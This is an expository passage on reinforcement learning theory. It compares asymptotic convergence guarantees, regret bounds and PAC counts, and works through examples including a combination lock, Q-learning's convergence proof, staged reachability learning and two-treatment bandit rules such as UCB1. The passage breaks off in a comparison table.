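# Regret and asymptotic guarantees in reinforcement learning: measuring the cost of learning

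## Learning while acting: the setting and three ways to score it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program isn't shown the right decisions. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that reflects how well things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because it has to try actions before it knows how good they are, for a while it does worse than if it had known the task from the start. Theorists deal with this loss in two main ways. An asymptotic guarantee establishes that, with unlimited experience, the program's behaviour becomes as good as the task allows, but it gives no time by which this happens. A regret bound caps the total reward the program gives up over a stated stretch of learning.

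The two can rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders. To see how, one needs the setting in some detail.

### States, actions, policies and values

The vocabulary is standard, and Murphy (2025) sets it out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent, or learner, is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of such a task as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a task can always be made to meet this condition by letting the state be a record of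 everything that has happened so far, though such states soon become too large to work with. The theory usually assumes that the learner knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the transition probabilities by acting.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes. Each episode begins in a starting state and runs for H steps, where H is the horizon, and then the environment resets. The value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns per episode.

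*Online Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, illustrates all of this with a combination lock. At each of H stages the agent faces a row of buttons. The right button takes it to the next stage, and any other sends it to a dead state, where it stays until the episode ends. The only reward is 1, for pressing the right button at the last stage. With three stages and ten buttons, a policy that always presses the right button has value 1. Pressing at random opens the lock one time in a thousand, so that policy has value 0.001. A policy that presses the right button at the first two stages and a random one at the third has value 0.1. If the lock is unreliable, so that even the right button fails one time in ten, the best possible value drops to 0.9³ = 0.729. Even an agent that knows the combination then lands in the dead state in more than a quarter of its episodes.

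The lock has so few states and actions that a learner can keep separate statistics for each state-action pair, such as how often it pressed button 7 at stage 2 and what followed. Researchers call such a task tabular because the statistics fit in a lookup table. With S states, A actions and a policy that may change at each of the H steps in an episode, the table has S × A × H entries, and S, A and H appear in most bounds for tabular tasks.

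Some tasks, which Murphy calls continual, never restart, so the score is the average reward per step rather than the total per episode. Another option for tasks without a fixed end is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for every step of delay. Gazi and colleagues describe discounting as a softened horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

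### Learning in a simulator and learning where actions count

How much the loss during learning matters depends on where the learning happens. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in the simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, and its makers then deployed the finished policy as a fixed controller. For an agent like this, thousands of bad early races use up only computing time.

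In some clinical trials of digital health programs, by contrast, the learner works on real participants from the start. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes two such trials. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to send someone a suggestion to be active, and Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing teeth. Every experiment affects a person, who may remove the app after enough badly timed prompts, and the learner then gets no more data from that person.

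Many systems mix the two. Developers train coding models mainly in simulated programming environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor also trains its model Composer on users' reactions. Cursor serves a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests the result, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Any faults the tests miss reach paying users until the next round.

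In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), the learner has a simulator. At each iteration it either takes a step in the simulator or resets it, then outputs its current best guess at an optimal policy. The guarantee is about those guesses. In Jamieson's online protocol, the learner selects a policy, runs it for a whole episode, and observes the resulting states and rewards before selecting the next policy. A bad policy in the simulator setting is only a recommendation that nobody has to follow, whereas in the online protocol the learner has already run it for an episode. One can write the same formula for both settings, but it measures different things in each.

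### The episode shortfall and what one can do with it

That formula is the episode shortfall. Write V* for the value of the best policy and π_k for the policy that the learner uses in episode k. Then

Δ_k = V* − (value of π_k).

The shortfall is zero when the learner plays an optimal policy and positive otherwise. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, as in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017), the shortfall can be as large as H. Because values are averages, luck within the episode does not affect the shortfall. On the unreliable lock, an agent that presses the three right buttons but fails to open it has a shortfall of 0 for that episode, while one that presses buttons at random and happens to open it has a shortfall of about 0.728.

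The shortfall is also meant for the analyst rather than the learner, because computing it requires V*, and anyone who knew V* would already know much of what the learner is trying to find out. Gazi and colleagues stress that the true regret is unobservable in a real deployment, so nobody can calculate it from a log afterwards. Theorems about regret are proved in advance for every task of a given kind.

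A learner that plays forever generates an endless sequence Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3, .... Dann and colleagues observe that the usual performance measures are all functions of this sequence's probability distribution. Three of these measures matter most here.

One way to score a learner is by the limit of Δ_k. In the definition that Palasamudram and colleagues adopt, a learner has an asymptotic guarantee if the value of its policy tends to the optimum with probability 1, meaning that Δ_k tends to 0. Poor performance in any finite number of episodes, however bad, doesn't affect this guarantee.

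One can add the terms up. Regret is the sum over the first K episodes,

R(K) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K,

and a learner is regret-free, or no-regret, if the average R(K)/K tends to zero. The name misleads, since the total itself may grow without end. The sum is also blind to how the loss is spread: one episode with shortfall 0.5 and fifty with shortfall 0.01 add the same amount.

Another score, usually written N_ε, is the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. Upper bounds on this count are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". The count doesn't measure how far a shortfall exceeds ε, and it leaves out shortfalls below ε entirely. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the sum of shortfalls with the count and adds a stricter criterion, an upper bound on each episode's shortfall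 that decreases as experience grows.

### How to read a bound

Theorists state their bounds in notation that deliberately omits constants and sometimes logarithmic factors. The claim R(K) = O(√K), read "big O of root K", means that R(K) is at most C√K for some constant C once K is large enough. The notation doesn't specify C, which could be 2 or two billion. The symbol Ω means that a quantity grows at least as fast as the expression that follows. Dann and colleagues define Õ, with a tilde, as big O up to extra factors that are polynomials in the logarithm. Logarithms grow slowly, but at a million episodes the natural logarithm of K is already about 14 and its square about 190, so two algorithms with the same Õ bound may perform very differently in practice.

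The rate of growth remains visible. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. If regret is O(√K), the average shortfall per episode is at most C/√K, and halving that bound takes four times as many episodes.

Regret bounds are often stated to hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" because regret is random. An algorithm learns from random transitions, so two runs on the same task produce different data, policies and regret. A bound that holds with probability at least 0.95 (δ = 0.05) may fail in up to one run in twenty, and it gives no limit on the regret in those runs. This failure rate applies to runs on each task, not to a share of tasks, because the bound must hold with the stated probability on every MDP in the class. Demanding more confidence usually loosens the bound fairly little, since δ typically enters through log(1/δ), which rises from about 3 to about 14 when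 the allowed failure rate drops from one in twenty to one in a million. Some papers instead bound the expected regret, which is the average over all runs, including the unlucky ones.

### Three learners

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and there are three hypothetical learners. Learner A (here A is a label, not the number of actions) has shortfall 0.5 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 0 after that. Learner B has shortfall 1/√k in episode k. Learner C has shortfall 0.5 in every episode whose number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 in all others.

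A, B and C are simplified, but each resembles real algorithms. A is like the method that Gazi and colleagues call explore-then-commit, which tries every option equally often for a fixed period and then sticks with whichever did best. A happened to commit to the right one. B follows the ordinary statistics of averaging, where the error after k noisy observations shrinks like 1/√k. C resembles several well-known algorithms that, as Dann and colleagues note, keep trying every action in every state forever, because the uncertainty they assign to a neglected action grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

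| | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shortfall tend to 0? | Yes, and it reaches 0 | Yes, but it never reaches 0 | No |
| Regret after 1,000 episodes | 500 | about 62 | 5 |
| Regret after 1,000,000 episodes | 500 | about 2,000 | 10 |
| Episodes with shortfall above 0.1 | 1,000 | 99 | infinitely many |
| Episodes with shortfall above 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,999 | infinitely many |

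A's regret stops at 1,000 × 0.5 = 500, so it is O(1). B's regret is a sum of terms 1/√k, and it is at most 2√K. This is because √k − √(k − 1) equals 1/(√k + √(k − 1)), which is at least 1/(2√k), so each term is at most 2(√k − √(k − 1)), and these bounds add up to 2√K. Jamieson uses the same inequality to turn shrinking uncertainty into a regret bound, and many of the square roots in this subject come from it. C has made 20 mistakes by episode one million, the last at episode 524,288, for a total regret of 10. Its regret grows only as fast as log K.

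Which of A and B has the lower regret depends on the number of episodes. A's total grows by 0.5 per episode until it reaches 500 and then stops, while B's keeps growing, but more and more slowly. B's total is lower from episode 11 until about episode 63,000, when it passes 500, and A's is lower from then on. Which has the lower count of bad episodes depends on the tolerance. B has far fewer episodes above 0.1 than A does, but about ten times as many above 0.01.

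A and B have the same limit, and so would a learner whose shortfall stayed at 0.5 for a billion episodes before dropping to 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) make this point in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, writing that asymptotic guarantees give "no insight into the transient performance", meaning how well the learner does before it settles on good behaviour.

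C has the lowest total regret of the three at every stage, and its average shortfall after a million episodes is 0.00001. Yet it never stops making mistakes, and they never get smaller. Its twenty-first, at episode 1,048,576, is as large as its first. All three learners are regret-free, but only A and B satisfy an asymptotic guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues object to regret-free guarantees for this reason, since they permit infinitely many non-optimal policies. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction between a shortfall that tends to zero and an average shortfall that does, and remarks that the averaged version allows bad mistakes as long as the time spent on them grows more slowly than the total time. C easily meets that condition, with 20 mistakes in the first million episodes and 30 in the first billion.

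## The case for guarantees in the limit

An asymptotic guarantee excludes a learner like C, whose mistakes neither stop nor shrink. One of the earliest such guarantees in reinforcement learning is for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps one number for each state-action pair and adjusts one after every step. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these numbers converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The theorem assumes very little about the task, but it is easy to overstate what it proves.

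### Q-learning and its convergence theorem

The number Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Write Q*(s, a) for the true value. Anyone who knows Q* also knows an optimal policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q* in each state. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry of its table:

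Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

The bracket is a new estimate of Q*(s, a), equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

In the reliable three-stage lock with γ = 0.9, every entry starts at 0 and stays there until the learner first opens the lock. The entry for the right button at stage 3 then rises to α. The next time the learner presses the right button at stage 2, that entry rises too, and later so does the one for stage 1. The entries for stages 3, 2 and 1 approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the learner never estimates a transition probability.

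Watkins and Dayan assume bounded rewards and a separate table entry for each pair. They also require the learner to try every pair infinitely often, with step sizes α_1, α_2, … on successive visits to a pair that satisfy

Σ α_i = ∞ and Σ α_i² < ∞.

The infinite sum of the step sizes ensures that the starting guess loses its influence. After n updates, the weight on the initial entry is (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_n). With α_i = 1/(i + 1), this weight is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. With α_i = 1/(i + 1)², the step sizes have a finite sum, and at least half the weight stays on the initial guess however much data comes in. The finite sum of squares controls noise. With a constant step size of 0.1, the starting guess quickly loses its influence, but each new random outcome still moves the entry by a tenth of the discrepancy, so the entry never settles.

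The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience (state, action, reward, next state), and the cards are stacked in order above the initial Q-table. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for a card with that pair. With probability equal to that card's step size, the player replays it, collecting its reward, moving to its next state, and continuing with the cards below. Otherwise the player discards it and keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table after n steps contains exactly the optimal values of the game played with the first n cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities converge to those of the real task, so its optimal values do too.

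Watkins and Dayan defend the requirement of infinitely many visits. They argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, since an action that the learner has tried only finitely often may have given poor results by chance.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists peer-reviewed papers, and the first edition of a textbook, that have major gaps in their convergence proofs. In response, Zhang proved the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In this version of the algorithm, step sizes depend on the total number of steps taken, as they usually do in practice, rather than on a separate count for each state-action pair. The proof must therefore also show that the step sizes used for each pair still sum to infinity.

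### Good estimates and bad behaviour

All of this concerns the table, and the learner may still act badly while filling it in. The update uses the best-looking next action whether or not the learner takes it, so the data can come from any policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, point out that choosing actions uniformly at random is enough. On the lock, a learner that presses buttons at random forever ends up with a correct table, but its policy still has value 0.001, so it falls short by 0.999 in every episode and its regret over K episodes is 0.999K. If someone stopped it after long enough and deployed the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in the table, that policy would be optimal.

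Zhang's computer-checked theorem is of this kind, since it assumes that the data come from one fixed policy.

A learner that acts greedily from the start can abandon the best action for good after a few unlucky outcomes. Singh and colleagues instead let exploration fade. They call a learner "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it tries every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often, while its policy tends to the greedy one. For example, it can take a random action with probability c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Exploration then never ends, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the probability were c/n(s)², the learner would take only finitely many random actions, and the convergence theorem would no longer apply.

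Under such a schedule, the acting policy converges to an optimal one as the table converges. But the learner can explore very little. With c = 0.5, it takes about seven random actions in a state during its first million visits there, an average of less than one for each of ten buttons. Singh and colleagues also note that a learner whose exploration fades adapts more and more slowly if the task changes.

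It also still takes wrong actions infinitely often, but their probability tends to 0, and so does the policy's shortfall. Learner C could meet the same standard by randomising. If it erred in episode k with probability 1/k, its shortfall would be 0.5/k, which tends to 0. It would still make about 14 mistakes on average in the first million episodes, and it would never stop making them.

For a long time, most results on how fast Q-learning converges assumed a fixed acting policy. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, let the policy change with the table of value estimates. Their learner acts uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise favours actions in proportion to how good they look. Getting the table's expected error below ξ takes on the order of 1/ξ² steps, ignoring logarithms. A fixed policy gives the same rate, but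 here the constants depend more heavily on how hard the task is to explore. They also bound the loss of the acting policy, which can be small only if the policy's remaining randomness is small.

Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy can take the learner from every state to every other, and they show that Q-learning needs this assumption even to converge in the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a task with a trap unless something resets the learner.

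### Little to know in advance, and the optimum at the end

The best argument for guarantees in the limit is that they require little from the user. A user of Q-learning doesn't have to supply a tolerance, a failure probability, the number of episodes or any fact about the transition probabilities. The Q-table still converges to Q* itself, whereas a PAC bound only guarantees a result within a chosen distance of the optimum.

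For some goals, a guarantee in the limit is also the only kind available. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that extend over time, such as "reach the charger, and never enter the stairwell". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that LTL goals are not PAC learnable in general. This means no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a bounded number of samples on every task, because no fixed number of trials can rule out a transition rarer than any seen so far. A finite-time guarantee is possible only if the learner is given extra facts about the MDP.

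The simplest goal with this difficulty is reachability, where the learner tries to maximise the probability of ever reaching a goal state. It has no time limit and no discount, and adding a discount can change which policy is best. Suppose one route reaches the goal for certain in 20 steps, and another reaches it in one step but only half the time. With γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, and the second is worth 0.45, so a learner that maximised the discounted reward would choose the less reliable route.

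### Guessing the missing number, stage by stage

Palasamudram and colleagues tackle reachability directly. PAC learning becomes possible given a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. Their algorithm has no such bound, so it guesses one and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is at least p_k = 1/2^k and looks for a policy within ε_k = 1/2^k of the optimum, allowing a failure probability of δ_k = 1/2^k.

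Each stage begins with N_k runs in a simulator. At each step the simulated agent takes a random action with probability μ, and otherwise one of the actions that looked best at the end of the previous stage. The algorithm counts where each action led and turns the counts into cautious transition probabilities by subtracting a margin from each observed frequency. After n tries the margin is

c = √(ln(2/δ_P) / (2n)),

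where δ_P is the probability of error allowed for that transition.

Suppose that in 1,000 tries an action has led to the goal 600 times and to a dead end 400 times. A margin of 0.05, for which δ_P is about 1.3%, gives cautious probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 and leaves 0.10 unassigned. The next part of the stage, bounded value iteration, treats this 0.10 as lost to get a lower bound of 0.55 on the chance of reaching the goal, and as won to get an upper bound of 0.65. Both bounds are 1 at the goal. Everywhere else they start at 0 and 1, and the algorithm repeatedly recomputes each state's bounds from those of its successors, using the best action each time. With enough data, both bounds approach the true value.

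Loops can stop this from working. If two non-goal states can lead back and forth to each other, each state's upper bound of 1 keeps the other's at 1, even if neither can ever reach the goal. The algorithm therefore looks for sets of states in which the agent can stay forever, merges each set into one state, and gives staying there a value of 0 unless the set contains a goal. It uses the guess p_k to decide whether a loop has no exit. If an exit has probability at least p_k, the chance of not seeing it in n tries is at most (1 − p_k)^n. At stage 4, p_k = 1/16, so 72 tries are enough to bring this chance below 1%. If the true exit probability is below 1/16, the algorithm may wrongly treat the loop as having no exit and have to correct the error at a later stage.

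Eventually 1/2^k falls to p_min or below, and the guess is true from then on. With enough simulated runs, the policy from stage k is then within ε_k of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ_k. To get from nearly optimal to optimal, Palasamudram and colleagues use the fact that the algorithm outputs only policies that assign one fixed action to each state. There are finitely many of these, so a positive gap, ε_diff, separates the best value from the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than ε_diff, any such policy within ε_k of the optimum must be optimal. K_opt is a stage from which the guess is true and ε_k is smaller than ε_diff. If p_min is 0.01 and ε_diff is 0.001, the guess becomes true at stage 7 and ε_k is small enough at stage 10, so K_opt is 10.

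A stage k after K_opt can still fail, with probability up to 1/2^k. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum equals the expected number of events that happen, and a count with a finite average can't be infinite with positive probability. In the example, the failure probabilities from stage 10 onwards sum to at most 1/512, so with probability 1 there is a last bad stage, and every policy after it is optimal. The argument would not work for a schedule such as δ_k = 1/k, because its sum is infinite.

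K_opt is a fixed number for a given MDP, but the last bad stage is random and may come later. In the example, the chance that at least one stage from 10 onwards is bad is at most 1/512, but it is not 0. Palasamudram and colleagues sometimes overstate the result slightly, writing as though only optimal policies could appear after K_opt.

Nor can a user read K_opt off in advance, because it depends on p_min and ε_diff, and both are facts about the unknown MDP. The paper does give a lower bound on the gap,

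ε_diff ≥ (2D)^(−2AS) · 2^(−2S),

where D is the largest common denominator needed to write any one action's transition probabilities as fractions. For seven states, two actions and transitions that are all fair coin flips (D = 2), the bound is 2⁻⁷⁰. On that basis one could promise nothing before stage 70.

### How soon optimal policies appeared

In the experiments, they appeared much earlier. Palasamudram and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, with one processor core and a limit of 36 hours per run. The policy stopped improving at stage 2 in the median benchmark and at stage 2.3 on average.

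| Benchmark | States | Best possible chance of reaching the goal | Stage at which the policy converged | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Philosophers MDP 3 | 956 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Firewire Abst | 623 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
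| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

On Rabin 3, the algorithm found an optimal policy after visiting 3.9% of the states. Zeroconf is weak evidence because its best possible chance of success is 0, which makes every policy optimal. The two benchmarks whose best possible chance lies strictly between 0 and 1 needed the most samples, and the measured success rate was 0.01 below the optimum on both.

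These results are encouraging about the method, but they don't test the guarantee, because the runs used far fewer samples than the theorem requires. By the theorem's formula, stage 2 alone would need more than 10¹⁷ samples of each transition if the relevant paths were ten steps long, and Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large". Their implementation uses a much smaller number, which grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered.

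The experimenters could also check each policy against a known optimum. An ordinary user sees only the upper and lower bounds. On the dining philosophers benchmark, these bounds began to converge around stage 16, although the policy had been optimal since stage 2.

The guarantee covers only the policies that the algorithm outputs. Inside the simulator, the agent keeps taking random actions at rate μ, which never has to decrease. If the agent were trained on a real robot instead, it could keep causing damage at a steady rate without contradicting the theorem.

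### An earlier route through average rewards

Le and colleagues had already shown that LTL goals, including reachability, are learnable in the limit. They translate the goal into an average-reward task and solve that. The translation needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then circles forever earns the same long-run average reward as one that circles and never visits. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine, which records relevant facts about the past. In this example, it counts visits and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

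To maximise the average reward, their algorithm solves a series of discounted tasks with an existing PAC method. In round k it sets the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/k, the tolerance to 1/k and the failure probability to 1/k². This works because some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and such a policy also maximises the average. In the earlier example with two routes, the certain route becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.964, which first happens in round 28.

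Le and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a round after which every policy is exactly optimal. Their proof also relies on failure probabilities with a finite sum. Palasamudram and colleagues understate this theorem when they say that Le and colleagues prove only that the values of the policies converge. The newer paper adds an account of when the policies become optimal, in terms of the MDP's transition probabilities and value gap, and an algorithm that people have run. Le and colleagues give no bound on the number of rounds, and explain that none is possible without further knowledge.

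### What early errors leave behind

Wang (2026), in *Understanding the Asymptotic Transience of Q-Learning via Distributional Expansion*, proves that a trace of a learner's early errors remains in the Q-table even if its greedy policy is correct from some point on. The result holds in a favourable setting, where a generative model supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair at every iteration, so exploration isn't an issue, and each state has a single best action.

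Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which tends to select those that happen to be too high. To isolate this effect, Wang compares the Q-table with a second table that starts from the same values and receives the same data, but uses the optimal action wherever Q-learning uses the maximum. The Q-table minus the second table after n iterations, D_n, is never negative. After a finite but random time, the greedy policy stays optimal and the maximum adds no new overestimation. The overestimation already in the table remains, but later updates shrink it. With the usual step sizes, proportional to 1/k, and a suitable constant, n·D_n converges to a random limit D, so the overestimation shrinks like D/n.

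Ordinary sampling noise fades more slowly, like 1/√n, so the standard limit theorem for Q-learning doesn't capture the inflation. But D can be large. Wang's example has one state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, minus a small amount δ. The average of D is then at least 1/(10δ), which is 2 for δ = 0.05 and 100 for δ = 0.001. A smaller δ makes the actions harder to tell apart, so noise inflates the learner's estimates for longer.

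The learner's reward forecasts are too high for a while, but the learner still ranks the actions correctly. In the example, and in any task where the optimal policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of state-action pairs, n·D_n tends to the same random amount for every entry in the table.

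## The case for regret: charging for every mistake made while learning

A convergence theorem puts no limit on what the learner loses before it converges. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, called such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". For many applications, they preferred an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the best possible performance and stays there to one that is sure to reach the optimum but learns slowly at first.

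Kaelbling and colleagues also found speed of convergence unsatisfactory as a measure. A learner may only ever approach the optimum, so somebody must decide how near is enough before timing its arrival. Measuring performance after a fixed time instead requires somebody to choose the time. Kaelbling and colleagues also warned that an algorithm built to reach the optimum as fast as possible may incur needlessly large penalties on the way. If only speed counts, a robot that finds the best route in 100 runs with 50 crashes beats one that takes 300 runs with 5 crashes. They thought regret more appropriate because it penalises mistakes wherever they occur in the run. Their one reservation was that results about regret were hard to obtain.

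### From two coins to many patients

Statisticians had been working on such results for decades. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a player with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can earn up to 50 cents less per toss, on average, than someone who knows which coin is better. If the player instead keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail, the long-run average shortfall is at most about 17 cents per toss.

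Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss tends to zero for every pair of coins. The player tosses whichever coin has done better so far, except at certain times fixed in advance. For example, the player could reserve tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for coin A, and tosses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on for coin B. These forced tosses never stop, so the player's estimates for both coins converge to the truth, but they take up only about 200 of the first 10,000 tosses and a shrinking share after that. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes the rule as a prototype for a class of methods in control engineering.

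Researchers now call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and each option an arm. A bandit is a reinforcement learning task with a single state. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, defined the regret after n rounds as

R(n) = nμ* − E[S_n],

where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and E[S_n] is the learner's expected total reward. They thought clinical trials a worthier setting for the problem than slot machines. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 40%, each patient who gets the worse treatment has a chance of cure that is lower by the gap, Δ = 0.2. Regret is then 0.2 times the expected number of such patients, or the number of cures lost because nobody knew at the start which treatment was better. This is the best argument for regret. An early patient counts as much as a late one, and a guarantee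 about the limit ignores any finite number of them.

### The choices inside the definition

Regret depends on the comparator, which is the behaviour we compare the learner with. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient and two treatments that each cure a different type. A doctor who gives everyone the same treatment cures half of them, whichever treatment it is. The doctor's regret is therefore zero against the best single treatment, but 0.5 per patient against a doctor who checks each patient's type first. Jamieson uses the more demanding comparator, and the resulting bound grows as if each combination of type and treatment were a separate arm.

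The unit of time also matters when an episode has many steps. For 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the square root is 100 if we count episodes and 1,000 if we count steps. An episode's shortfall can also be split among its steps. Jamieson's lecture proves that the shortfall equals the probability that the policy reaches a given state at a given stage and takes a given action, times that action's gap, summed over all stages, states and actions. The gap is the value lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. On the reliable three-stage lock with ten buttons, a wrong press in a live state has a gap of 1. Random pressing makes its first wrong press at the first stage with probability 0.9, at the second with probability 0.09 and at the third with probability 0.009, which add up to the shortfall of 0.999. Presses in the dead state add nothing, because no button there is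 better than another.

A high-probability bound can also serve as a bound on the expected regret if δ is small enough. For a learner with N arms and T rounds, Jamieson proves a bound of

2√(2NT ln(2NT/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With two arms, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,040. The other 5% of runs could lose up to 100,000 each, which could add 5,000 to the expected regret. Setting δ to 1/100,000 raises the bound to about 6,250 but reduces this extra term to 1. One could also use the rewards received rather than their means, but then luck enters the score. Among 100,000 patients who all get the better treatment, the number of cures has a standard deviation of about 155.

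Some algorithms require the number of rounds as an input. When that number is unknown, a standard remedy is to run the algorithm for 1 round, then restart it for 2, then 4, 8 and so on. If the original algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most C√n, the restarted version's regret is at most about 3.4C√n, whatever n turns out to be.

A rule's regret varies with the pair of coins it faces. Robbins asked which rule has the smallest loss on the worst pair. A Bayesian would instead average the regret over a prior, a probability distribution that says how likely each pair is. For a known number of tosses, Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to compute the best strategy under a prior by working backwards from the last toss, but the computation must cover every possible tally of heads and tails for each coin. With two coins and 100 tosses, there are about 4.6 million tallies. A rule can also have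 low average regret but do badly on pairs that the prior treats as rare. Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, showed that some simple rules approach optimal performance as the number of tosses grows, both on average over a prior and on each fixed task.

### Three ways to treat 100,000 patients

One doctor uses constant exploration to choose between the two treatments with cure rates of 60% and 40%. The doctor picks a treatment at random for 10% of patients and gives the rest the one with the better record. Through the random choices, 5% of patients get the worse treatment, however long the trial lasts. This loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 cures per patient, or 1,000 over 100,000 patients, and early misjudgements add slightly to the loss.

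Another doctor uses explore-then-commit, testing each treatment on m patients before settling on one. This trial phase costs mΔ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their true means, the worse treatment comes out ahead with probability at most e^(−mΔ²). That mistake costs Δ for each of the n − 2m remaining patients, so

R(n) ≤ mΔ + (n − 2m)Δe^(−mΔ²).

A small m raises the risk of committing to the worse treatment, while a large m gives that treatment to too many patients during the trial phase. The best m here is about 208, which gives a bound of 41.6 + 4.9, or about 46 lost cures. Almost every run loses 41.6 cures, but up to one in 4,100 commits to the worse treatment and loses nearly 20,000.

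To choose m, the doctor needs to know both the gap and the number of patients. If the cure rates were really 52.5% and 47.5%, testing 208 patients per treatment would lead to the wrong choice about 15% of the time. Over a million patients, the expected loss would be about 7,700 cures.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 that needs neither number. It relies on optimism, which means acting as if the most favourable model consistent with the data were true. After trying each treatment once, UCB1 gives each a score equal to its average result so far plus a margin

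√(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of patients so far and s is the number who have had that treatment. The next patient gets the treatment with the higher score. A neglected treatment's margin slowly grows, so the rule eventually tries it again.

To bound the regret, Auer and colleagues count how often UCB1 picks the worse treatment. While both averages are within their margins of the truth, the better treatment's score is at least its true mean. The worse treatment's score is at most its own true mean plus twice its margin, so it can win only if that margin is at least Δ/2. After (8 ln n)/Δ² patients, the margin is too small for this. The averages may also stray outside their margins, but the probability of this falls so fast with t that it adds at most π²/3 patients to the expected count, however long the trial. The expected number of patients given the worse treatment is therefore at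 most (8 ln n)/Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by Δ gives

R(n) ≤ (8 ln n)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

For 100,000 patients, this allows about 2,307 of them to get the worse treatment, at a cost of 461 cures.

| Rule | Must know in advance | Cures lost among 100,000 patients | Cures lost among 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exploration at 10% | nothing | at least 1,000 | at least 10,000 |
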